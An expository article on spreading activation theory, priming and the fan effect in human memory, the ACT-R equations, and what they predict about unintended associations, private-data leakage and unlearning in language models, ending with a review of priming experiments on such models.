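# Spreading activation theory and unintended associations in language model outputs

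## Spreading activation, priming and the fan effect in human memory

Spreading activation is a theory of how people retrieve what they know. In this theory, memory is a network of concepts, and activating one concept, for instance by reading a word, passes some activation along links to related concepts. The related concepts then come to mind more easily for a short time, whether or not the person needs them. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s to explain reaction times and errors in memory experiments, and it is still a standard account of why people recognise the word *doctor* faster just after reading *nurse*.

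Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce unintended associations. An irrelevant word in a question can affect the answer. A person's name can bring out a stereotype or a private detail, and a fact that engineers tried to remove can reappear when a question is about something related. Spreading activation could explain these effects, rather than just offer an analogy with human memory, only if it makes predictions that could prove false. The human experiments determine what those predictions are.

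### The semantic network

The theory started in computing. In the 1960s Ross Quillian wrote programs that stored word meanings in a semantic network, with a node for each concept and links for relations such as "is a" or "has". To find how two words were related, a program spread activation outwards from both nodes until activation from the two met at a node in between. Quillian published the theory in 1967. Its best-known version is in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (Collins and Loftus, 1975). Collins and Loftus note that Quillian wanted to show how to build human meaning into a computer rather than to explain data. They added the assumptions needed to explain experiments, such as those on how quickly people verify sentences or categorize things.

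Two of the assumptions matter most here. The first is that links have weights, so a strong association carries more activation than a weak one. If all links were equal, the network would not explain why people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is one. The second, as Koriat (1981) summarizes it, is that activation falls off gradually with distance from the original concept. McKoon and Ratcliff (1992), in *Spreading activation versus compound cue accounts of priming*, combine these assumptions when they describe spreading activation theories, in which the amount of activation that reaches one word from another depends on the number and strength of the links between them.

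A network with the five nodes *lion*, *mane*, *tiger*, *stripes* and *zebra* can illustrate the process. The link weights, made up for this example, are 0.6 between *lion* and *mane*, 0.8 between *lion* and *tiger*, 0.5 between *tiger* and *stripes*, and 0.5 between *stripes* and *zebra*. Each node passes on its activation multiplied by the weight of the link.

1. Someone reads *lion*, and its node goes to 1.0.
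2. *Mane* receives 0.6 and *tiger* receives 0.8.
3. *Tiger* passes on half of what it has, so *stripes* receives 0.4.
4. *Stripes* passes on half of that, and *zebra* receives 0.2.

*Stripes* now has a head start, although lions have none and nobody mentioned tigers. (The sum leaves out activation that flows back towards *lion*, and the fading of activation over time.)

If the person had read *lion* and *zebra* together, *stripes* would receive 0.4 from one word and 0.5 from the other, for a total of 0.9. A cue is anything in a question or scene from which retrieval starts, such as a word or a name. A target's convergence is the number of cues present that link to it, which for *stripes* is two here. A concept can become highly active when several cues each activate it only moderately.

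### Priming

Semantic priming means that people process a word faster, or are more likely to process it, after a word related to it in meaning. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) established the effect in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* with an experiment on twelve high school students. In this task, called lexical decision, the students saw two strings of letters, one above the other, and pressed "yes" if both were words and "no" if either was a nonword such as MARB. Some of the word pairs were common associates, like BREAD and BUTTER or NURSE and DOCTOR. The experimenters shuffled the partners to make the other word pairs, such as BREAD and DOCTOR. The same words appeared in both conditions, so neither their length nor their familiarity can explain a difference between the conditions.

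Students took 855 milliseconds on average to respond "yes" to associated pairs and 940 to unassociated ones. Eleven of the twelve showed a gap of more than 30 milliseconds. Twelve other students then judged whether the two strings were of the same type, both words or both nonwords. Like the first task, this one did not require them to think about what the words meant. They again responded faster to associated pairs, averaging 1,055 milliseconds against 1,172 for unassociated ones, and made fewer errors, 2.4% against 8.7%.

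Meyer and Schvaneveldt offered a passive "spread of excitation" between nearby memory locations as only one possible explanation of their results. The other was that memory works like a magnetic tape, on which a second item takes less time to read if it lies close to the first. They could not decide between the two from their data, though one side result fitted the tape explanation better. Researchers have since proposed other theories of priming, including the compound-cue theory that McKoon and Ratcliff presented as an alternative to spreading activation. The priming effect is solid, but it is weaker evidence for the network than textbook accounts suggest.

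A sharper test is whether activation can spread through a concept that nobody has mentioned. *Lion* and *stripes* are related mainly through *tiger*. Balota and Lorch (1986) found that seeing *lion* first helps people read *stripes* aloud faster, but doesn't speed up lexical decisions about it. McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, found the effect in lexical decisions too, as we would expect from step 3 of the five-node example.

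People may also respond faster to an associated word because they expect it. Half of the word pairs in the 1971 experiment were associates, so an alert student could have come to expect one. James Neely (1977) set expectation against association. Participants saw a category name and then a string of letters to judge, with a delay between the two that varied from 250 to 2,000 milliseconds. Neely told them that the word after BODY would usually be part of a building. At the shortest delay, participants responded faster to *heart* after BODY than after a neutral row of Xs, even though they were expecting a word like *door*, and *door* itself had no advantage. When the delay was 700 milliseconds or more, they responded quickly to *door* and slowly to *heart*.

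Neely proposed two processes. Activation spreads quickly and automatically along existing links, without slowing responses to other words. Deliberate expectation takes longer to set up, can follow an arbitrary instruction, and slows responses to unexpected words. The two processes are probably less distinct than this, since a later, similar experiment found that misleading cues slowed people down after only 200 milliseconds. Even so, an association can affect a response while the person is trying to think of something else.

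### The fan effect

If a concept can spread only a limited amount of activation, the number of associations it has should affect retrieval. This number is called the concept's fan, and the fan effect is that people retrieve any one fact about a concept more slowly or less accurately as its fan grows.

John Anderson demonstrated the fan effect in 1974 by having participants memorise 26 invented sentences about people and places, such as "A hippie is in the park" and "A lawyer is in the store". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. Participants practised until they could answer every question of the form "Who is in the park?" without a mistake. Then they saw sentences one at a time and pressed a key to say whether they had studied each one. The new sentences paired the same people and places differently, so participants could not answer correctly just by recognising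 the words.

People took 1.111 seconds to accept a studied sentence when its person and place each had a fan of one, meaning each appeared in only one studied sentence, and 1.357 seconds when each had a fan of three. Response times for new combinations rose similarly, from 1.197 to 1.465 seconds. Everyone knew all the facts well, and the delay came only from how many other facts shared the same person or place.

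Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, attributes the result to limited capacity. Activation starts from every concept in the sentence at once and spreads down all the links. The more links a concept has, the less activation each one carries, and the longer the right fact takes to reach a threshold of activation. The fans of person and place had roughly equal effects, which counts against the simpler idea that people look up one of the two and search from there. To reject a new sentence, people wait for activation from the different concepts to meet and answer "no" if it has not met in time. They have to wait longer when the fans are large, or they would wrongly reject facts they know but are slow to retrieve.

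In a later experiment on the fan effect, Anderson compared a person about whom participants had learned two facts, each practised three times, with a person about whom they had learned four, one practised three times and the others once. A fact practised three times made up half of the practice in both cases, and participants retrieved it about equally fast. The better model therefore divides activation according to the relative strength of the links. This matters for any system with a great deal of knowledge, because a long list of weakly learned facts does little to slow retrieval of a strong one.

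The fan effect also occurs with real people. Lewis and Anderson had participants learn fantasy facts about famous figures, for example that Napoleon Bonaparte was from India. The more fantasy facts participants had learned about someone, the longer they took to confirm true facts they had known about that person for years.

Taken at face value, the fan effect implies that experts should be the slowest to recall anything about their own subject. Anderson calls this the paradox of the expert and reports evidence against it. People took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator, but 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh. People know more facts about a famous person, which slows retrieval, but they have also had more practice with each fact, which speeds it up. Anyone predicting that facts about well-known subjects will be hard or easy to retrieve therefore has to specify which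 of these effects they are relying on.

Some experiments find the fan effect only under certain conditions. Gabriel Radvansky's *The Fan Effect* (1999) argues that this is because people organise facts into models of whole situations, and that spreading activation cannot account for the full range of data by adjusting the weights of concepts.

### Errors from association

Spreading activation can produce wrong answers as well as slow ones, and the wrong answers are closer to the problem with language models. King and Anderson taught people pairs of sentences with a shared subject, such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer". The participants then judged whether a verb and a noun had come from the same sentence. "Touched" and "lawyer" had not, but both were linked to *doctor*, so activation from the two words met there. People were much slower to reject such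 combinations, and more often accepted them, than when the two sentences had nothing in common.

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, built on a 1959 experiment by James Deese. They had people study lists of twelve words that were all associates of one word not on the list. For example, the list for *sleep* included *bed*, *rest* and *awake*. When people wrote down what they remembered straight afterwards, they included the missing word 40% of the time.

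Convergence can explain this. Each of the twelve words sends a little activation to *sleep*, and the sum makes it about as available as a word that was on the list. On this account the person retrieves *sleep* correctly, in a sense, but is mistaken about why it came to mind. People may also think of *sleep* while they study the list, and the recall figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The size of the error also depends on the material. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to produce the error. The rate varied widely between lists, and for those at the upper end, 60% or more of the participants made the error.

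### The ACT-R equations

ACT-R ("adaptive control of thought–rational") puts numbers on the theory's two claims so far, that more links mean less activation for each and that activation adds up. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe it as a set of modules for perception, movement, goals and memory, coordinated by a system of rules. It is also software in which researchers build models of people doing tasks, and they still use it. For example, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, chose the fan experiment as one of their three test cases.

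ACT-R's *Unit 5* (2005), a tutorial for new users, gives the activation of a stored fact as

A_i = B_i + Σ W_j S_ji

The symbols mean the following:

- A_i is the activation of fact i.
- B_i is its base-level activation, which is higher for facts that the person has used often or recently.
- W_j is the weight of cue j, the share of attention that it gets. The weights normally add up to 1, so two cues have 0.5 each.
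- S_ji is the strength of association from cue j to fact i. It is zero if the cue has no part in the fact.
- Σ means that the products W_j S_ji are summed over all the cues present.

The software can also add random noise, which the examples below leave out. The strength of association depends on the fan:

S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

Here S is a constant, the maximum strength of association, fan_j is the fan of cue j, and ln is the natural logarithm. Activation then turns into time:

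Time_i = F e^(−A_i)

F is a scaling constant in seconds, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The time gets shorter as activation increases.

In an example with S = 2 and B = 0, two cues weighted 0.5 each both belong to the fact. If each cue has a fan of 1, then ln(1) = 0, both strengths are 2, and the activation is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. If each has a fan of 3, then ln(3) is about 1.10, and both strengths and the activation are about 0.90. With F = 0.63 seconds, the value in the tutorial, retrieval takes 0.63 × e^(−2.0), or about 0.085 seconds, in the low-fan case and about 0.256 seconds in the high-fan case. The time triples when the fans triple because the exponential undoes the logarithm. When two cues weighted 0.5 each both point to a fact, retrieval time is proportional to the square root of the product of their fans.

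Activation is also higher when cues converge on the same fact. In the same example, if both fans stay at 1 but only one of the two cues belongs to the fact, activation drops from 2.0 to 1.0, almost as much as if both fans had tripled. Adding a third, irrelevant cue to the original two lowers activation to about 1.33, because the weights must still add up to 1 and each falls to a third.

The ACT-R software counts each concept as an associate of itself, so a lawyer who appears in one sentence has a fan of 2 in the formula. The tutorial sets S at 1.6. For "The lawyer is in the store", both strengths are then 1.6 − ln(2) = 0.907, and retrieval takes 0.254 seconds. Reading the words, starting the retrieval and pressing the key add a constant 0.83 seconds, for a total of 1.084 seconds. Participants in the 1974 experiment took 1.111 seconds. The table gives the times in seconds for all nine conditions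 with studied sentences, with the observed time before the slash and the ACT-R time after it.

| | Person in 1 sentence | Person in 2 | Person in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in 1 sentence | 1.111 / 1.084 | 1.174 / 1.142 | 1.222 / 1.190 |
| Place in 2 | 1.167 / 1.142 | 1.198 / 1.212 | 1.222 / 1.271 |
| Place in 3 | 1.153 / 1.190 | 1.233 / 1.271 | 1.357 / 1.339 |

The model fits the data well, though the tutorial chose S and F to produce that fit. For studied sentences, the two constants affect the predictions only through one combined number, which is the same for all nine cells, so they could not be tuned to each cell separately. Participants' response times were a little less regular than the predictions. When the person in the sentence had a fan of one, participants responded slightly faster if the place had a fan of three than if it had a fan of two.

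With S = 2, the formula's strength of association falls below zero once a cue has eight associations, a number that laboratory fans never reach. The cue would then make its own facts harder to retrieve. Applying the equation to a famous person, with hundreds of known facts, requires choosing a much larger S or dividing activation by relative strength.

### Language models and unlearning

A language model produces text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It turns each token of the prompt, the text that the user supplies, into a long list of numbers called a representation. The representations then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts every representation using the tokens that came before it and what the model learned in training. The model then uses the final representation of the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.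 The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them over an enormous quantity of text to make the actual next token more probable. Together, the trained parameters make *doctor* or *nurse* more likely when the other word is present, but nobody designs a network of concepts, and the model has no node for *doctor* or link from it to *nurse*. Engineers use "activation" for any number that a unit inside the model outputs, which is different from the quantity A_i in the equations above.

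This way of storing knowledge makes facts hard to remove. A company may have to remove someone's personal data, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon, but the model has no single entry to delete. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the offending text, which means paying for the full training again. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen information. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. A common method is to continue training with the goal reversed for the forget set, so that its text becomes less probable, while training normally on the retain set to preserve the model's other behaviour. If the forget set is a biography of one novelist, the retain set might contain biographies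 of other novelists. After successful unlearning, the model can still discuss those novelists as before, but its output contains no more information about the first one than if it had never been trained on the biography.

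## What the theory predicts for a language model

A language model has no explicit network of concepts, so spreading activation theory can make predictions about it only after someone decides which parts of the model correspond to nodes, links and activation. Some of these correspondences are close, and others are very weak. The predictions also depend on what it means for a fact to be well connected, because the theory includes two kinds of connection with opposite effects.

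### Matching the theory to a model

*Spreading Activation in an Attractor Network With Latching Dynamics* (Lerner, Bentin and Shriki, 2012) describes the theory in terms of nodes, links, activation, decay and a threshold. Activation starts to decay when outside input to the original node stops, and a word reaches awareness only if its node's activation crosses the threshold.

Activation is the part of the theory with the clearest counterpart in a language model, the probability of a token. Researchers can measure the probability of *stripes* after a prompt that contains *lion*, then replace *lion* with *table* and compare. Probability has to replace response time as the measure because a standard model does about the same amount of computation for easy and hard tokens. Researchers can also convert the representation at a middle layer into a ranking of tokens to find associations that are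 active inside the model but don't appear in the output.

No one can point to a link in a language model's parameters. Researchers can only measure its effect, which is how much one word raises the probability of another. This effect can be stronger in one direction than the other, as it is in people, who think of *baby* when they hear *stork* much more readily than the reverse. But it is circular to explain the effect by links that were measured from the effect itself. The strength of an association has to come from a separate source, such as human word-association data, counts of how often two words occur together in the training text, or facts that the researcher invented and trained into the model.

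A language model represents a concept as a pattern over many units rather than as a single node, and the same units take part in the patterns for other concepts. This makes it hard to count a concept's fan (the number of facts linked to it) from inside the model, so the count usually has to come from an outside list of facts.

The idea that activation decays over time fits a language model poorly, because earlier tokens remain available in full at every step. A cue's effect may weaken as more text separates it from the answer, but only if the model learned from its training text that distant words matter less.

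A language model also has no activation threshold. It always picks some token, so even a weakly active association surfaces when it is more active than its competitors. Leaks should therefore be more common with open-ended prompts than with prompts that have one obvious continuation.

### Convergence and fan have opposite effects

A fact can be well connected because several cues in a question lead to it, which is convergence, or because it belongs to a subject about which there is a lot to know, which means a large fan. In the ACT-R equations, convergence raises the target's activation, whereas a large fan lowers it by dividing activation among more facts. "Well-connected facts leak more" and "well-connected facts survive unlearning" therefore each contain two predictions, one for each kind of connection.

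Take a question with two cues, each with half the weight and a fan of 3, and keep the earlier values S = 2 and B = 0. If both cues are linked to the target, its activation is about 0.90, as before. If only one is, the activation is half that, 0.45. The same sum for other fans gives this table:

| Fan of each cue | One cue linked to the target | Both cues linked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
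| 3 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A target linked to two cues of fan 6 has less than half the activation of a target linked to one cue of fan 3, so counting connections alone would rank the two targets in the wrong order.

In its last step, a language model computes a score for each token and makes the token's probability proportional to e raised to that score. If ACT-R activation worked like such a score, raising it from 0.45 to 0.90 would make the target about 1.6 times as likely relative to its competitors. And because e^(S − ln fan) equals e^S divided by the fan, a single cue with all the weight would divide a fixed amount, e^S, equally among its associations.

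The amount of fan needed to cancel out a second linked cue depends on S. With S = 2, raising both fans from 3 to 5 is enough. With S = 5, they would have to rise to 22. The theory does not fix S for a language model, so the equations do not predict whether facts about a famous person, which have many connections of both kinds, should be easier or harder to retrieve overall. They do predict the direction of each effect when the other stays constant, so an experiment has to vary one while holding the other constant. Even in people, the effects of two related words shown before a target do not always add up as they would in a simple network.

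### Rival predictions for leakage and unlearning

Suppose a prompt mentions that a man keeps bees and asks the model to guess the colour of his front door. If mentioning the bees makes *yellow* more likely, an irrelevant association has leaked into the answer. Convergence predicts that also mentioning his lemon trees will make *yellow* more likely still. The fan effect predicts that a word with many associations should affect more answers than a word with few, but affect each one less. An experiment that measures only one expected association, such as *yellow*, could therefore miss most of the leakage from a word with many associations.

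For private information, the cues are identifying details. A first name, an employer and a town may each fit thousands of people, but one person's home address is linked to all three. Convergence predicts that the address is much more likely to leak when all three are in the prompt. The fan effect predicts that a common name alone will reveal less than a rare one, because its activation is divided among everyone who shares it.

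Predictions about unlearning need a further assumption, because the theory does not cover what unlearning changes. Unlearning might weaken the fact itself and leave the links to it in place. In the example with fans of 3, suppose unlearning lowers the fact's base-level activation from 0 to −0.6, and retrieval requires a total activation above 0. A question with one linked cue then gives 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15, which is too low to retrieve the fact, while a question with two gives 0.90 − 0.6 = 0.30, which is enough. The fact would seem to be gone when someone asked about it directly, but the model would retrieve it when the question also mentioned something related. On this assumption, facts with many cues left in the retain set are the hardest to remove.

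Fan has the opposite effect. A fact about a subject with many other facts starts with less activation, so less unlearning is needed to push it below the threshold. Any score for knowledge entanglement, meaning how connected a fact is to the rest of a model's knowledge, therefore has to separate the cues that converge on the fact from the other facts that compete with it.

The fan equation also predicts that unlearning one fact should improve the model's recall of related facts. If unlearning deletes one of three facts about a person, the person's fan drops to two, and the strength of each remaining link rises from 0.90 to 2 − ln(2), or 1.31. Engineers usually fear the opposite, that unlearning will damage the retain set, and limited capacity cannot explain such damage.

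### When extra knowledge helps people

Whether related facts help or interfere also depends on the question. Smith, Adams and Schorr (1978) solved part of the paradox of the expert, also known as the paradox of interference. *The effects of integrated knowledge on fact retrieval and consistency judgments*, by Reder and Ross, reports that the 1978 study found no interference between facts about a concept if the facts shared a theme. Reder and Anderson (1980) then showed that this holds only if people can answer by judging what is plausible. When the false sentences also fitted the theme, people had to retrieve the exact fact, and the fan effect returned.

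In Reder and Ross's experiment, 33 participants memorised facts about invented characters. One character, Alan, bought a train ticket, heard the conductor call "All aboard" and arrived on time at Grand Central Station. He also did his laundry and fell while skiing. In one task, participants had to say whether they had studied an exact sentence. When the unstudied sentences were also about trains, participants took longer the more train facts they had learned about Alan, but the number of train facts made no difference when the unstudied sentences were about something else.

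In another task, participants judged only whether a sentence was consistent with what they had learned. In this task, they were faster and more accurate the more train facts they knew. They were also slower in every task when a character had more themes, although in the exact-sentence task this applied only to sentences they had studied. The number of facts in irrelevant themes did not affect response times.

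Reder and Ross explain the pattern with an extra layer in the network. The facts about trains connect to a node for that theme, which connects to the node for Alan. People who need only a plausible answer can stop at the theme. The more facts the theme has, the stronger the link to it.

Most questions people ask a language model are closer to the consistency task, because a fluent, plausible answer is often enough. A stereotype is one such answer, so extra knowledge on the same theme should make the model more likely to produce it. Related knowledge should also help the model pick out a removed fact in a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are implausible. Exact details such as dates and phone numbers should show the usual interference from similar facts.

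The theory may also be too easy to adjust, as the dispute between Gabriel Radvansky and Anderson and Reder suggests. In 1993 Radvansky, Spieler and Zacks reported that a larger fan causes more interference under some conditions than others. Radvansky argued that people can represent several objects in one room with a single mental model, but need several models for one object in several rooms. Anderson and Reder (1999) kept spreading activation and argued that people pay more attention to some kinds of cue, which changes the weights W_j. In the ACT-R equations, raising a cue's fan from 1 to 3 lowers activation by W × ln(3), which is 0.22 for a weight of 0.2, 0.55 for a weight of 0.5 and 0.88 for a weight of 0.8.

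*The Fan Effect*, Radvansky's reply, rejects this solution. Whichever side is right about people, a researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results can fit a large fan effect or almost none. For a language model, the weights therefore have to be fixed in advance, for instance by treating all cues as equal. No set of the model's own "attention weights" is an obvious measure of W_j. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to a layer's adjustments, and they add up to 1, as W_j does, but each layer has many separate sets of them.

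### Priming without spreading activation

A language model could show priming even if no activation spreads between concepts inside it. *A Retrieval Theory of Priming in Memory* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 1988) proposes that people combine the first word (the prime) and the target into a compound cue and match it against memory. If the two words are associated, the match is better and the response is faster. The benefit arises only once both words are present, so reading *bread* does not activate *butter* in advance. In two experiments, Ratcliff and McKoon tested how many connected concepts priming can cross and how quickly it fades as other items intervene, and they concluded that their theory fitted both sets of results better than spreading activation did.

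The theory fits language models fairly well. A model processes the whole prompt at once, and training has made it more likely to produce familiar combinations of words. The model also scores every possible next token against its representation of the prompt, which is a kind of matching.

Distributed models are a third explanation. *A Distributed-Memory Model of Semantic Priming* (Masson, 1995) represents what people know about a word as a pattern of activity over a set of units. Related words have similar patterns. After *bread*, many units are already in the right state for *butter*, so the network settles faster.

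In *Semantic and Associative Priming in a Distributed Attractor Network*, Plaut (1995) trained a small network to derive the meanings of 128 artificial words from their spellings. The words came in eight categories, and words in the same category had overlapping meanings. Each word also had one associate from a different category, which Plaut presented straight after it about a fifth of the time. The network started each word in the state left by the previous word, so it could learn from the order of the words as well as their meanings. After training, it settled faster on a word that followed a member of the same category, and the benefit was much larger when the word followed the one it was associated with. The associative benefit persisted when an unrelated word came in between, which earlier distributed models had struggled to explain. Activation spread between units in this network,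 but the units represented features of meaning rather than concepts.

Plaut and Booth (2000), in *Individual and developmental differences in semantic priming*, went further and argued that a single mechanism of this kind could replace spreading activation, expectation and any later check on whether two words are related. Borowsky and Besner (2006), in *Parallel Distributed Processing and Lexical–Semantic Effects in Visual Word Recognition*, objected that nobody had shown that the network could tell words from nonwords with the same spelling structure, which is the whole of the lexical decision task. They also pointed out, as the reply *More modeling but still no stages* acknowledges, that the network relies on meaning to make lexical decisions, yet some brain-damaged patients make them normally despite impaired knowledge of meaning. These problems are serious for a theory of how people recognise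 words but matter less for language models, where the question is whether overlapping patterns and word order can produce priming by themselves, and Plaut's simulation shows that they can.

Distributed models and the fan equation make different predictions about unlearning. In a distributed model, if two facts depend on the same units, changing the parameters that produce one should disturb the other, and more so the more alike their patterns are. The fan equation predicts that unlearning one fact will make the other easier to retrieve.

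### What mediated priming settled

Psychologists hoped to choose between these theories with mediated priming, the effect of *lion* on *stripes* through *tiger*. Spreading activation predicts a small effect. The other two theories seemed to predict none, because lions and stripes share few features and don't make a familiar pair.

Lexical decision experiments at first failed to show mediated priming. McNamara and Altarriba tested others' suggestion that people making these decisions check whether the target is related to the prime, and lean towards "nonword" if it seems unrelated. *Stripes* seems unrelated to *lion*, so this check would hide any priming. In one experiment, McNamara and Altarriba removed directly related pairs such as *lion* and *tiger* from the test list, which left people little reason to check. In a second, they used a task that discouraged checking. Mediated priming appeared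 in both experiments. In further experiments it was smaller than direct priming, as the theory predicts, and also occurred with new words.

McKoon and Ratcliff answered that the mediated pairs were weakly related after all. They found just as much priming between words such as *deer* and *grain*, which word-association data linked neither directly nor through a third word. *Mediated Priming in High-dimensional Meaning Space* describes four experiments that contradict this answer but are also hard for spreading activation to explain. Mediated priming depended on whether the two words occurred in similar contexts, not on weak direct relations or on how often the words occurred together. Pairs that did not share contexts showed no priming, even though a third word connected them. These results fit HAL, a computer model that learns word meanings from the contexts in which words appear.

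Lerner and colleagues later obtained mediated priming from a distributed network. In their simulation, 500 units stored 16 concepts in four groups of related patterns, with a few overlaps between groups. Such a network normally settles on one pattern and stays there. They made the connections from active units weaken with use, so the network eventually moved from one pattern to another, usually one that overlapped with it. This kind of network can move from *lion* to *tiger* to *stripes* without a node for any of them.

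Mediated priming is therefore real in people, but it no longer counts as proof that activation travels along links between concepts. It would prove even less in a language model, which learned about words entirely from their contexts. If *lion* makes *stripes* more likely, the reason may be that both words appear in passages about zoos. However, researchers can run an experiment on a model that is impossible with people. They can train it on invented facts that connect A with B and B with C, always in separate texts, then remove the connection between B and C and check whether A still makes C more likely.

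Spreading activation thus leads to five predictions that experiments on language models could contradict:

1. A related word in the prompt makes a target likelier, and a word related to it only through a third word does so to a smaller extent. The smaller effect disappears if the model loses the connection in the middle. If the effect persists, shared contexts are the better explanation.
2. The more facts a model has learned about a cue, the lower the probability of each one, provided that all the facts had equal practice. The effect is clearest for exact details and may reverse when any plausible answer will do.
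3. With fan held constant, an irrelevant, biased or private association surfaces more often the more cues in the prompt converge on it.
4. Prompts that cause more enrichment, the process by which a model adds many attributes of a subject to its representation, produce more unintended associations in total, though each one need not be likelier. The associations that surface are among those that were already active inside the model.
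5. After unlearning, a fact is likelier to return when a question contains several cues linked to it, and facts with many such cues in the retain set are the hardest to remove, once the subject's fan is taken into account. Other facts about the same subject become easier to retrieve, or at least no harder. Damage to them would favour a distributed explanation.

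## Whether language models show priming, fan effects and false memories

Researchers have run versions of the classic memory experiments on language models. Models show priming, although much of the evidence is indirect. They also make more mistakes as fan grows, but not the mistakes the fan equation predicts. False memories were rare in one model and absent in two others.

### Comparing models with human reaction times

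Some studies test only whether a model's knowledge of words matches the pattern of priming in people. Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, compared word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings, from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with the reaction times of 768 students on 6,646 lexical decision items. They measured the similarity of two embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated words. *Lime* and *lemon* scored 0.35, and *tourist* and *lemon* scored −0.03. On average, similarity was highest for the pairs that people associate most strongly, lower for weaker associates and lowest for unrelated words. The students' reaction times increased in the same order.

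Embeddings were most alike for words that overlap in meaning, such as antonyms, and much less alike for words that go together in phrases, such as *mountain* and *top*, whereas the students' priming depended little on the type of pair. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect that *stork* brings *baby* to mind more readily than the reverse. The bigger limitation is that the comparison doesn't present one word after the other, so it measures what the model has learned about words but not how one word affects its processing of the next.

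For *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, Kinney (2025) had two versions of Google's Gemini build semantic networks from 4,988 words by listing which of the others each word was related to. Kinney then compared the networks with 423,889 trials from a priming experiment on people. For all 32 networks, people took longer to recognise a target the more links separated it from the prime, as Collins and Loftus would expect. The smaller Gemini model made denser networks, which predicted reaction times better, even though about a quarter of the links it produced involved words that were not on the list. Gemini can therefore write down a network that resembles human associations, but this does not establish that it uses a similar network when it answers other questions.

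Predicting how much priming a particular pair of words will produce is harder. Rojewska (2026) tried this for 935 English word pairs in a bachelor's thesis, *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models*. The correlation with human priming was 0.216 for the better of two OpenAI embedding models and 0.286 for fastText, an older and much simpler method trained on film subtitles. Even fastText therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation between pairs. Rojewska also asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI chat model, to rate how strongly one word brings the other to mind. These ratings hardly predicted priming, with a correlation of 0.055, so asking a model for ratings is not a good way to get an independent measure of association strength.

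The N400 is a human brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word does not fit its context. *Strong Prediction* (2024) compared two possible causes: the word's improbability in context and its difference in meaning from the words around it. GPT-3's probabilities explained the size of the N400 better than similarity of meaning did, and better than the two combined. If people find some words easier because they predict them, a model trained to predict words would show similar effects without any spread of activation between related concepts.

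### Priming in what models write

The more direct test is to put a prime in the prompt and measure the probability of the target. Colombi and Strapparava (2025), in *Semantic Priming in GPT*, gave GPT-4o mini a prime followed by a sentence with a gap, such as "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes". The target was *above*, and the prime was either *below* or the unrelated *postage*. The software returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so the target's probability was missing in 201 of 500 trials. Among the 127 targets with probabilities for both primes, the related prime made the target significantly more probable. When Colombi and Strapparava replaced the missing probabilities with statistical estimates, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.088).

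They take this as a sign that priming in the model is fragile. But a target is usually missing from a list of the most likely tokens because it is improbable. Estimates based only on the targets that made the list would tend to be too high, and if unrelated primes pushed more targets off the list, these estimates would hide the effect the experiment was meant to detect. The result for complete pairs has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the hardest cases. Using a model whose probabilities are all available would avoid both problems.

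Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, looked at the text that models generate rather than at probabilities. They tested seven base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model completed a sentence such as "The student sent the …" that followed another full sentence. English can express giving with a prepositional object ("gave the book to the man") or a double object ("gave the man the book"), and the researchers counted how often the completion had the same structure as the sentence before it. The table gives the range across the seven models.

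| What came before the unfinished sentence | Completions with a prepositional object | Completions with a double object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7–10% | 1–4% |
| A sentence with neither structure | 8–10% | 2–4% |
| A sentence with the other structure | 18–22% | 4–5% |
| An unrelated sentence with the same structure | 24–31% | 7–12% |
| The same, with a noun from it repeated | 31–38% | 17–28% |

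The structure of the earlier sentence clearly carries over to the completion. For prepositional objects, however, more than half of the increase over the first row also occurred after a sentence with the other structure, so much of the increase may come from the earlier sentence describing someone giving something. Completions that copied the structure were also closer in meaning to the earlier sentence and shared more words with it, though Pucci and colleagues do not claim that one kind of repetition causes the other.

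The counts came from a classifier. In a sample of 2,700 completions that people labelled, the differences mostly went the same way, but only one of the six comparisons with no earlier sentence was statistically reliable. The more important limitation for spreading activation is that the experiment measured how far models repeat or stay close to what they have just read. Neither it nor the other priming studies here tested whether *lion* makes *stripes* more likely when nobody has mentioned tigers.

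### Does priming fade?

In spreading activation theory, activation fades unless something renews it. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested this with repetition priming, in which the prime and the target are the same word. They had 15 models classify nouns as living or non-living. Each noun appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other nouns between appearances.

All seven base models became much more confident of the right answer when a noun was repeated, and the benefit did not shrink as the gap between occurrences grew. In most of the eight instruct models, which were further trained to follow instructions, the benefit was smaller and faded with distance. In two of them, repetition made performance worse. Forty people who did the same task with fewer words sped up from 648 to 539 milliseconds between the first and fourth occurrence, and their benefit also faded with distance.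 A second task, in which the models and another group of people filled gaps in sentences, showed a similar contrast.

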